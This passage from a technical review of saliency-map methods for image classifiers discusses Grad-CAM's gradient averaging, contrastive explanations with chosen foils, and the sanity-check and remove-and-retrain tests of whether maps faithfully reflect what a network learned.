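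The weights can also contain shared evidence. In the earlier example, a filter for a dog's face had weights of 3, 2 and −2 for "husky", "malamute" and "flute", and a filter for grass had weights of −1, −1 and 1. Suppose the network computes each logit by averaging the feature maps and applying these weights. Adding 10 to all three grass weights then raises every logit equally, so the probabilities don't change. But the values on the grass become 9, 9 and 11, which makes all three maps brightest there. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes how class activation maps in general can be distorted this way, with a feature made brighter or dimmer in the heatmap without changing any probability.

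Averaging the gradients removes more of the class. Suppose a filter in an early layer responds to fur, and a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The filter's activation is 1 on both animals. Later layers can tell the animals apart, so the gradient differs between the two places:

| Target class | Gradient at the cat | Gradient at the dog | Average | Grad-CAM map | Map without averaging |
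|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 3, −1 |
| "Dog" | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1 | −1, 3 |

The gradients differ between labels, but averaging them across locations removes the difference. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each location, without averaging, keeps it.

Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging gradients across positions at the last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50. The network averages each feature map before computing the logits, so every position already has the same gradient. In earlier layers the loss can be severe. Rebuffi and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with the Pointing Game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls on the named object. Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at its best layer, but at most other layers it scored below the 69.6% achieved by always pointing at the centre of the image.

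HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, skips the averaging, but its maps can still contain evidence shared between labels. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proves that one can add any picture to a network's HiResCAM maps without changing the softmax output.

### An attempt at a common explanation

Image recovery and collapse to one direction began as separate theories of similar-looking pictures. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) try to derive both from one property in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive-only rule all delete terms from the backward signal, which brings it closer to the network's activations. They call this a negative filtering rule.

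Their first theorem extends the image-recovery result to all of these methods and relaxes the condition on the random weights, which must still favour no direction but no longer need to follow a bell curve. Their second theorem applies to a layer whose weight vectors have equal lengths and lie at right angles to each other. In such a layer, a signal already aligned with the layer's activations gives a better match to the layer's input than a random signal does. Repeating this step layer after layer leads back to the image.

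Zheng and colleagues tested the account on VGG-16. The maps recovered the image about as well with random weights spread evenly across all directions as with weights drawn from a bell curve, but did much worse when the weights were concentrated in some directions. When the researchers set most of the weights in the top layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content. They count this as evidence against the theory of Sixt and colleagues, which they read as implying that no change to the top layers could alter the map.

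That objection is weaker than it looks, because setting most weights to zero tends to produce columns that are zero or at right angles to each other, and Sixt and colleagues excluded those cases from their theorem. Zheng and colleagues also changed the network's weights rather than the target class, so their experiments test class sensitivity only indirectly. The common explanation leaves out shared evidence and the averaging in Grad-CAM, neither of which involves deleting terms from the backward signal.

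Zheng and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from their theory, treating these maps as pictures of the information the network used, not as scores for pixels. In one experiment, they fed the maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network was right more often on images for which it made much the same decision from the map alone as from the full image. A map can therefore help show how reliable a prediction is, even if the map for another label would look the same.

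### Which mechanisms apply to transformers

The argument about shared evidence also applies to transformers, because it depends only on the model ending in a softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret ran their experiments on a convolutional network, so their results don't show how large the shared term is in a transformer.

The collapse theorem is about matrices, so it isn't limited to one kind of network. A positive-only rule would produce the same kind of chain of matrices in a transformer, and the maps would converge if the theorem's conditions held. But Sixt and colleagues measured the collapse only in convolutional networks. Skip connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, could slow the mixing in transformers, though ResNet-50 also has them and its maps still collapsed.

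Of these results, Nie and colleagues' proof of image recovery applies least well to vision transformers. It relies on ReLU and on small filters that each cover one patch of the image, whereas transformers usually replace ReLU with a smoother function and use attention to combine information from the whole image. The proof therefore doesn't show that guided backpropagation would recover the image in a transformer.

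Adaptations of Grad-CAM that average gradients over all the patches can lose the difference between "cat" and "dog", as in the fur example. Keeping a separate gradient for each patch avoids this loss.

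## Why this label rather than another

In the four-pixel example above, "husky" and "malamute" had nearly the same map, but subtracting one gradient from the other gave (1, −1, 0, 0), which separated the breeds. Several methods build saliency maps from such differences. A map built this way addresses why the label is "husky" rather than "malamute", which is narrower than "why husky?" and often the question the viewer had in mind.

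### Facts and foils

A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" Philosophers call the first alternative the fact and the second the foil. Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that the answer must cite a difference between the two, namely a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the foil's history. Fur can therefore help explain why a network output "husky" rather than "flute", but not why it output "husky" rather than "malamute", because both dogs have fur.

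Tim Miller argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people who ask "why?" usually have a foil in mind, an alternative to what happened, even if they don't mention it. His survey brought this idea to computer science from research on how people explain things to each other. Wang and Wang point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022) that people want to know why the network chose one class and not the others, but most saliency methods describe a single logit, the network's raw score for one class, which contains no information about the other classes.

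### The gradient of the log-probability

The softmax function already compares the classes, so one way to get a contrastive map is to differentiate its output instead of a logit. Taking the logarithm of the probability of class $c$ separates the target from the comparison:

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

The gradient of the last term is an average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities:

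$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

Evidence common to all classes cancels out. Adding the same function $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to one, to the average as well.

The average includes the target class itself. Collecting the target's terms gives

$$\nabla \log P_c = (1-P_c)\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla S_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{P_k}{1-P_c}$$

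Each weight $\alpha_k$ is one rival's share of the total probability of all the rivals. If "malamute" is the only rival, its weight is 1 and the "husky" map is a multiple of (1, −1, 0, 0). This holds for all three versions of the four-pixel classifier, including the one whose logit maps highlighted an irrelevant third pixel.

With more than two classes, the map depends on the foil. Suppose the classifier also knows "flute", with a gradient of (0, 0, 5, 0), and gives the three labels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%:

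| Question | Map |
|---|---|
| Why husky? (logit only) | (11, 10, 0, 0) |
| Why husky rather than malamute? | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Why husky rather than flute? | (11, 10, −5, 0) |
| Why husky rather than the others, weighted by probability? | (3.5, 1.75, −1.25, 0) |

The second pixel counts against "husky" when the foil is "malamute" and in its favour when the foil is "flute". In the weighted map it counts in favour, which is correct, since brightening the pixel raises the probability of "husky" at the expense of "flute". But a viewer who was wondering why the label wasn't "malamute" would draw the wrong conclusion.

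The factor $1-P_c$ brings back the weakness of probability gradients described earlier, that the map almost vanishes when the network is confident. Subtracting the two logits' gradients directly avoids this. Another solution is to start from the foil. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), a review, describes a version of Grad-CAM that uses the gradient of the loss between the predicted class and a rival. If that loss is $-\log P_{\text{flute}}$, its gradient is

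$$-\nabla \log P_{\text{flute}} = \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k - \nabla S_{\text{flute}}$$

When the network is almost certain of "husky", the average is almost entirely the "husky" gradient, so the result is close to the full difference between the "husky" and "flute" gradients.

### Subtraction in the backward pass

The earliest of these repairs dealt with methods that pass only positive signals backwards, whose maps hardly change with the label. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, found that the "elephant" map of a photograph with an elephant and a zebra also highlighted the zebra. Their contrastive version works as follows:

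1. For the target's output unit, "elephant", it constructs an imaginary "non-elephant" unit by reversing the sign of every incoming weight.
2. It passes a signal from each unit back through one layer, using positive weights only, and subtracts the second signal from the first.
3. It sends the difference down through the remaining layers and sets negative values in the final map to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ordinary and contrastive maps with the Pointing Game on photographs where the named object was small and shared the scene with other objects. On the PASCAL VOC collection, the contrastive maps of one network pointed to the right object 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary maps. The contrastive maps were worse at outlining an object. When the researchers drew a box around the highlighted area in ImageNet photographs, the box was wrong 57.0% of the time, compared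 with 38.7% for the ordinary maps. The contrastive maps usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object, which makes the outline less accurate but doesn't necessarily make the map a worse explanation of the label.

"Non-elephant" is an odd foil because it uses no information about any other class. Suppose the four pixels are units in the last hidden layer, each with an activation of 1. None of the "husky" weights (11, 10, 0 and 0) is negative, so the "non-husky" unit has no positive weights and sends nothing back. The subtraction therefore removes nothing, and the "husky" and "malamute" maps remain as similar as before.

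Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the same idea to Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. With the positive-only rule, they had found almost identical maps for a photograph's top three labels, and even for a random mixture of ten labels. Their method makes one map $R$ by sending the target's score back to the pixels, and a second map $R_{\text{dual}}$ by sending back the same score from the opposite concept. It then keeps the positive part of the difference:

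$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

In one version, the opposite concept is the target unit with its weights reversed, as in Zhang and colleagues' method. In the other, all the other classes share the score equally. Both maps distribute the same total, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction.

The contrastive maps separated herds of zebras and elephants in the same photograph. To test the maps on ImageNet, Gu and colleagues covered a small patch at each map's brightest point and measured how far the correct class's score fell. On VGG16, the average fall was 0.37 for the original method and 0.38 and 0.39 for the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation did best, at 0.45, although its maps are nearly the same for every label. So a method can score well on this test by finding pixels that matter to the label, even if those pixels also matter to rival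 labels.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps. When the 999 other classes share the score equally, "malamute" has very little influence on the "husky" map. The subtraction removes what a husky shares with the average ImageNet class, so a dog's face may remain in the map.

Sixt and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that subtraction does not undo the collapse to a single direction. In the earlier example, the "cat" and "dog" signals were (41, 40) and (40, 41) after four steps. Their difference is still (1, −1), but it is now small relative to the signals. After 16 steps, the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use would round both signals to the same values, and the difference would disappear. Before then, rescaling the map for display hides how small the difference has become.

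Sixt and colleagues found that the contrastive maps of Gu and colleagues looked much like the tiny difference between their own "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" maps. They accept that Zhang and colleagues' method is more sensitive to the class, because the subtraction introduces negative numbers at the last layer. But the layers below still use only positive weights, and Sixt and colleagues argue that a network with more fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive again. Subtraction works better with methods based on the true gradient, which don't have this problem.

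### Weighting the rivals by probability

Wang and Wang apply the contrast to gradient methods, including Grad-CAM. If $\phi^c$ is the ordinary map for class $c$, their contrastive map is

$$\phi^c_{\text{contrastive}} = \phi^c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \phi^k$$

The weights are the same $\alpha_k$ as in the log-probability formula, so a program doesn't have to make a map for every class. It can differentiate the target's probability instead of its logit and get the same result up to scale. For Grad-CAM, it must also omit the final ReLU to keep evidence against the class on the map.

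They compared this weighting with two simpler choices on photographs from a collection of 200 bird species. Subtracting the plain average of all the other classes left Grad-CAM's maps almost unchanged, because positive and negative values from different classes cancelled out. Subtracting only the strongest rival gave the top two species exactly opposite maps, but left out the third. In one photograph, the bird's head was evidence for both the first and the third species. The weighted map showed that the head favoured the third, but the map with a single rival did not.

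Wang and Wang also blurred parts of the photographs. They chose images where the runner-up had a probability above 10% and kept only the regions that its map marked as evidence for it, or only those marked as evidence against it. They then measured the runner-up's share of the probability it divided with the top class. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code:

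| Study | Regions kept | Share before | Share after, Grad-CAM | Share after, contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | For the runner-up | 29% | 41% | 78% |
| Wang and Wang | Against the runner-up | 29% | 42% | 14% |
| Eriksson and colleagues | For the runner-up | 29% | 46% | 76% |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Against the runner-up | 29% | 40% | 20% |

With ordinary Grad-CAM, the runner-up's share rose even when only the evidence against it remained. The regions identified by the contrastive maps moved the decision in the right direction. Eriksson and colleagues also found that the contrastive maps of the top two classes were nearly complementary, while the ordinary ones differed mostly in intensity. They point out that the comparison favors the contrastive maps, because a method that differentiates the probability will naturally do well on a test that measures probability.

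The advantage mostly disappeared when one class dominated. On photographs where the runner-up had a probability below 10%, the top class averaged 98.5%. Keeping only the evidence for the top class changed that average to 98.1% with ordinary Grad-CAM and 97.9% with the contrastive version. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the remaining probability is then spread over many unlikely classes, whose maps tend to cancel out, so the contrastive map reverts to the ordinary one. A user who wants to know why a confident network didn't label an image "flute" therefore has to name "flute" as the foil.

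For vision transformers, the result depended on which saliency method was made contrastive. Contrastive Grad-CAM mostly produced maps with no visible relation to the image. Eriksson and colleagues had more success with a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout, which multiplies the attention from successive layers to trace information back to the image patches. In a photograph of a meal for which the network's candidate labels were pad thai and rice, the map for pad thai highlighted the noodles, the map for rice highlighted the rice, and the contrastive version added detail.

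### CASE

CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose alongside their overlap test, removes shared evidence by projection instead of subtraction. It has four steps:

1. It counts how often the network confuses each pair of classes on a validation set, and picks the three classes most often confused with the target.
2. At the last convolutional layer, it computes the gradient $t$ of the target's logit and the average gradient $r$ of the three rivals' logits.
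3. It removes the part of the target's gradient that points along the rivals' average:

$$t' = t - \lambda r, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t \cdot r}{r \cdot r + \epsilon}$$

4. It multiplies what is left by the feature maps, adds up the results, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the map.

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Using one, three, five or ten rivals made little difference to the results.

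Projection is less reliable than subtraction at removing evidence that cancels in softmax. In the four-pixel example, with "husky" as the target and "malamute" as the only rival, step 3 gives different answers for classifiers that behave identically:

| Added to both logits | Subtraction | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1.05, −0.95, 0, 0) |
| −10 × (pixel 1 + pixel 2) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
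| 100 × pixel 3 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1.00, −1.00, 0.01, 0) |

In the second row, the projection misses the second pixel, although brightening it still favours "malamute". Projection also removes everything if the target's gradient is an exact multiple of the rivals' average, even when the target's is twice as large and the evidence clearly favours the target. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for this and found none where less than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient remained. That limit is lenient, since a map with only 1% of its gradient left would pass.

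CASE chooses rival labels by class rather than by photograph. For a husky in an unusual pose, the classifier's runner-up might be "wolf" while CASE removes evidence for three other breeds. When the top two labels are often confused, CASE removes each label's direction from the other's map, so the method itself produces some of the low overlap that Williamson and colleagues report.

Their test of removing the top 5% of pixels, described earlier for VGG, is therefore a useful check. The average falls in confidence on all four networks, in percentage points, were:

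| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 20.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.7 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| LayerCAM | 16.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| Ablation-CAM | 17.0 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| Score-CAM | 20.6 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.7 |

On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM. On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE did not differ significantly from any other method tested. On VGG, it did worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as better than CASE on VGG, but Grad-CAM++ is well below CASE in the figures.

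CASE therefore gained class sensitivity with little loss in performance on this test, except on VGG. But the test measures confidence in one label, which can fall because the network can no longer detect the dog at all. To test an explanation of "husky rather than malamute", we need to check whether removing the highlighted pixels narrows the gap in confidence between those two labels.

### Sorting maps by question

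Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose tests of this kind, based on a classification of the questions a map can answer. One axis is the reference frame, which is either a single target or a target and a foil. The other is granularity, which is either one class or a group such as "dogs". To make a map for each question, they change the score that the saliency method explains:

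| Question | Score to explain |
|---|---|
| Why sports car? | $S_A$ |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | $S_A - S_B$ |
| Why sports car and not another car? | $S_A - \sum_{k \in G} S_k$ |
| Why car? | $\sum_{k \in G_A} S_k$ |
| Why car and not truck? | $\sum_{k \in G_A} S_k - \sum_{k \in G_B} S_k$ |

The classification is useful because the same map can help answer one question but not another. A map that highlights fur texture may help tell a husky from a shih-tzu, but it doesn't explain why the network answered "dog" rather than "cat".

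The formulas for groups have a flaw if the scores are logits, as in their version of Grad-CAM. Their "car" group has ten classes, so the third formula subtracts nine logits from one. Evidence that raises all ten logits equally therefore lowers the result by eight times that amount instead of canceling out. Subtracting the average of the nine would fix this. The last formula has the same problem unless both groups are the same size.

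To test an explanation of "why B rather than A?", Elisha and colleagues black out the most highlighted 10% of the image, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they record the probability of A minus the probability of B, then they calculate the area under the resulting curve. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Iterated Integrated Attributions scored 25.1, contrastive Grad-CAM 22.6, and a contrastive version of Integrated Gradients 13.5. Iterated Integrated Attributions is an earlier method by some of the same researchers, and it combines gradients from several layers.

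They also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because the tests for groups gave higher scores. That doesn't follow, because each test averages different probabilities over a different number of classes, so a score of 46 on one isn't comparable with a score of 5 on another.

### One word rather than another

The log-probability formula also applies to a language model, which uses softmax to choose the next word, or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might continue with "are". A map for "are" mixes the evidence that a verb comes next, that it should be plural and that it should be in the present tense. Using "is" as the foil should cancel much of the evidence for a present-tense verb, and a model that has learned the grammar should then rely on "keys". The plural evidence should cancel instead if the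 foil is "were".

Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig developed this approach in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). They found that contrastive maps agreed better than ordinary ones with the words that should determine the choice grammatically. The maps also helped people guess which of two words a model would predict. A foil matters more for language models than for most image classifiers, because nearly every word in the vocabulary is a possible alternative and most are irrelevant to the user's question. Elisha and colleagues note that saliency maps for text are still often presented without a stated foil, so a reader can't tell whether a map explains "why positive?" or "why positive and not negative?"

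### How much of Rudin's critique remains

Contrastive maps largely solve the problem of one map serving for several labels, provided that the underlying method uses the true gradient. The map for "husky rather than malamute" is the map for "malamute rather than husky" with every sign flipped, so the two can be the same only if both are blank. A blank map can be informative. In the earlier example of a network that computes one score for both breeds and adds 1 to "husky", the contrastive map is correctly zero everywhere, because the photograph had no effect on the choice between the breeds. The map must be displayed without rescaling, however, which would turn rounding errors into a visible pattern.

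Rudin's argument about a classifier that is always wrong is also weaker for contrastive maps, because it depends on the maps being identical. If someone swaps the names "husky" and "malamute", every value on the contrastive map changes sign. However, a viewer would notice the swap only if they knew which features should favour a husky.

Her complaint about papers that show only the correct class's map extends to contrastive maps. Someone has to choose the foil, and a convenient choice can make a map look persuasive while a more plausible rival goes unexamined. A contrastive map may also make people more confident without making them better informed. Wang (2023), in *Counterfactual based Saliency Map Towards Visual Contrastive Explanations for Neural Networks*, reports that users' confidence rose significantly with contrastive maps. But in Achtibat and colleagues' study of image borders, the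 most confident participants were the least accurate.

A contrastive map still shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Wang and Wang acknowledge that their explanations are still heatmaps. If blue eyes favour "husky" and brown eyes favour "malamute", a correct contrastive map highlights the eyes and marks them as evidence for one breed over the other. This narrows the search to a small part of the photograph, but the viewer still has to find out whether the network responded to the colour of the eyes, their shape or the fur around them.

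## Whether the map depends on what the model learned

A contrastive map can separate "husky" from "malamute" and still misrepresent how the network distinguished them. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and it is different from class sensitivity. A program that outlines pointed ears when someone types "husky" and long thin objects when someone types "flute", without ever running the classifier, produces maps that are class-sensitive but not faithful. Conversely, the earlier network that gives "husky" a constant advantage of 1 over "malamute" has exact gradient maps that are identical for the two breeds.

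Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain which parts of an image a deep network relies on. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, by damaging the network and checking whether the map changes, or by damaging the image where the map is brightest and checking whether the output changes. They also train networks on artificial data for which they know which features matter.

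### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested the minimal requirement that a network's saliency map should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They compared each new map with the original, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

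"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also shuffles the training labels to break their link to the images, then trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
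| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more fragmented |
| Guided backpropagation | Did not change | Changed, but still marked most of the digit as positive |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the weight test.

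Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results because both methods multiply by the image, which doesn't change when the weights are randomised. With Inception v3, a bird was still recognisable on these maps after several blocks were randomised. The correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost immediately when the values kept their signs, but stayed high when only absolute values were compared. A viewer who sees only absolute values could therefore mistake a randomised network's map for a trained network's map.

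The weight test changes the model rather than the target class, but the two tests are related because the last layer has a separate set of weights for each label. Choosing a new target and randomising the last layer therefore both change where the backward pass starts, and a method that ignores those weights should fail both tests. Sixt and colleagues found that the methods that had failed their random-label test also produced nearly the same map after the later layers were randomised.

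They also confirmed a bug in the 2018 study's code that had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. The original finding that these maps never change was therefore too strong. The main criticism still held, because guided backpropagation maps still did not change when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer with working code.

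### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector doesn't use the classifier, so its output can't explain the classifier's label. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with saliency maps for three photographs and found that the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. This fits the proof that guided backpropagation partly recovers the image. People can easily mistake such a map for an explanation because they expect the evidence for "bird" to be where the bird's outline is.

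Edges can appear on a plain gradient map too. Take a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter with weights $w$ over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Let $a$ be 1 where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

In a uniform area of an image, a filter is active everywhere or nowhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. Along an edge, it is active in some positions and not in others, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the saliency map. This happens even if the filter's weights are random.

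Rudin's claim that saliency maps tend to highlight edges is therefore right for several methods, but a map that shows edges may still depend on what the model learned. The gradient in this example is exact, and a classifier that recognises birds by their outlines should produce a map of outlines.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine whether a saliency method passes a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so maps of a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group of five classes, here the espresso. With both plain gradients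 and guided backpropagation, maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps of a random network highlighted both halves, so both methods passed.

The result shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training, but it doesn't answer Sixt and colleagues' objection, which concerns the later layers that choose between the labels. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with an entirely random one, so the maps could differ because of the early layers alone. The evidence on the new tasks also consists of example pictures, without averages over many images.

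Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank saliency methods. A method scores better on the test when its maps from before and after randomizing the weights are less similar. Two images of random noise have almost no similarity, so a method that drew only noise would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may help explain why they score well.

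A faithful map should also keep some of its content after the later layers are randomised. If the untouched early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether trained or random, so the patch should stay blank. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two groups have the same number of activations but one group's are ten times as strong, there is at most about a 3% chance that random weights let the weaker group's total exceed a positive total from the stronger group. In ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much information past a randomised layer that the logits before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated.

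Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with a test that blurs the patches each map ranks highest and measures how far the network's output falls. In the blurring test, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does badly on the weight test. They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but not which of two passing methods is better. A good score on the blurring test doesn't show that the map depends on the label, and neither does a good score on Gu and colleagues' patch-covering test, in which guided backpropagation also did well.

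*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that some of the maps' behaviour under randomisation also depends on how the new weights are drawn. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a new transformer's layers and takes the low similarity between the maps from before and after as a sign that they show what the model sees. Given the result about noise, the test does not support so strong a conclusion.

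### Prominent features and useful features

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained working networks to learn different things and compared their maps. They made three versions of a set of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a clue to the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless as a clue. The third had no watermark.

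They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The scores below are the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, so 0.5 is chance:

| Watermark in training | Tested with the clue | Tested with a useless watermark | Tested without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue to the label | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
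| Useless | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The network in the top row had clearly learned to use the watermark, because it did much worse when the watermark no longer predicted the label. If saliency maps show what a network has learned, this network's maps should give the watermark far more importance than those of the network in the middle row.

Clark and colleagues tested DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses many baselines) and two versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when a test image had the watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever network they used. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark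 had been a clue or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in maps for networks trained on images without watermarks.

An edge detector showed the same upward shift, which seems to support Rudin. But Clark and colleagues then reversed the coding of brightness, so that darker pixels had higher values. This left every edge in place, and the networks were about as accurate as before. The watermark still raised the ratio for DeconvNet and for the version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation that treats positive and negative contributions separately. It now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and the other version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, and mostly did so for Integrated Gradients. So some methods seem to respond to edges and others to the numerical size of the pixel values, the latter being expected of methods that multiply by the input.

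A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. All the methods except DeconvNet gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

These results are strong evidence against using such maps to discover that a network relies on a watermark, but weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. A faithful map should highlight a watermark that affects the network's output, even if the watermark isn't a clue to the label. The bottom row of the table suggests that the watermarks did affect the output, since accuracy fell when they appeared. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values and didn't target the maps at a particular class, which could hide the difference between a watermark that counts towards "dog" and one whose effect has no consistent direction. They used one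 type of network with default settings and did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

The most common test of faithfulness is to delete a map's highest-ranked pixels, as Williamson and colleagues did, and measure how far the network's score or accuracy falls. But the network may fail only because the damaged photographs look unnatural.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A ResNet-50 was right on 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered images still held most of the information, which the original network couldn't use.

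They therefore proposed to remove and retrain:

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the damaged images and average their test accuracy.

Deleting the pixels that a good map ranks as most important should make accuracy fall faster than deleting pixels at random. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random on three large collections of photographs. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random.

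Deletion and retraining can disagree because they measure different things. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that deletion tests the particular model, while retraining tells us more about which features matter in the dataset. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and a network uses only the first. A faithful map highlights only the first pixel. Deleting that pixel ruins the network's predictions, so the map passes the deletion test. But a retrained network can switch to the second pixel and lose no accuracy, so the same map fails the retraining test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed.

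*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. One good network may rely on the first of two correlated pixels, and an equally good one on the second, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them. Averaging over many models gives a stable answer but no longer ranks the correlated features against each other. The paper's examples are decision trees and linear models, not image classifiers, but neighbouring pixels are usually correlated too.

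Retraining tests also tend to favour blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks retrained on small photographs lost no accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, and smoothing another method's maps brought them up to a similar level. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that processing a map without using the model or the data can often improve its score. Such processing can't add information about the model, so the better score doesn't mean the map is more faithful. They trace the effect to this preference for blurry maps, and found the same pattern in a variant of the test called ROAD.

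Researchers still use the simpler deletion test, which does not retrain the network. The deletion figures given earlier from Williamson and colleagues (2025) and Elisha and colleagues (2026) both come from this kind of test. Clark and colleagues also object that it gives higher scores to maps that highlight suppressors, which are features that carry no information about the label but help the model clean up another feature. For example, if one pixel contains a signal plus haze and another contains only the haze, a good model subtracts the second from the first, so deleting the haze pixel harms the prediction. A higher score for marking that pixel is appropriate if the test is meant to show which features the model uses, but not if it is meant to show which features predict the label.

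### Gradients and the evidence in a particular image

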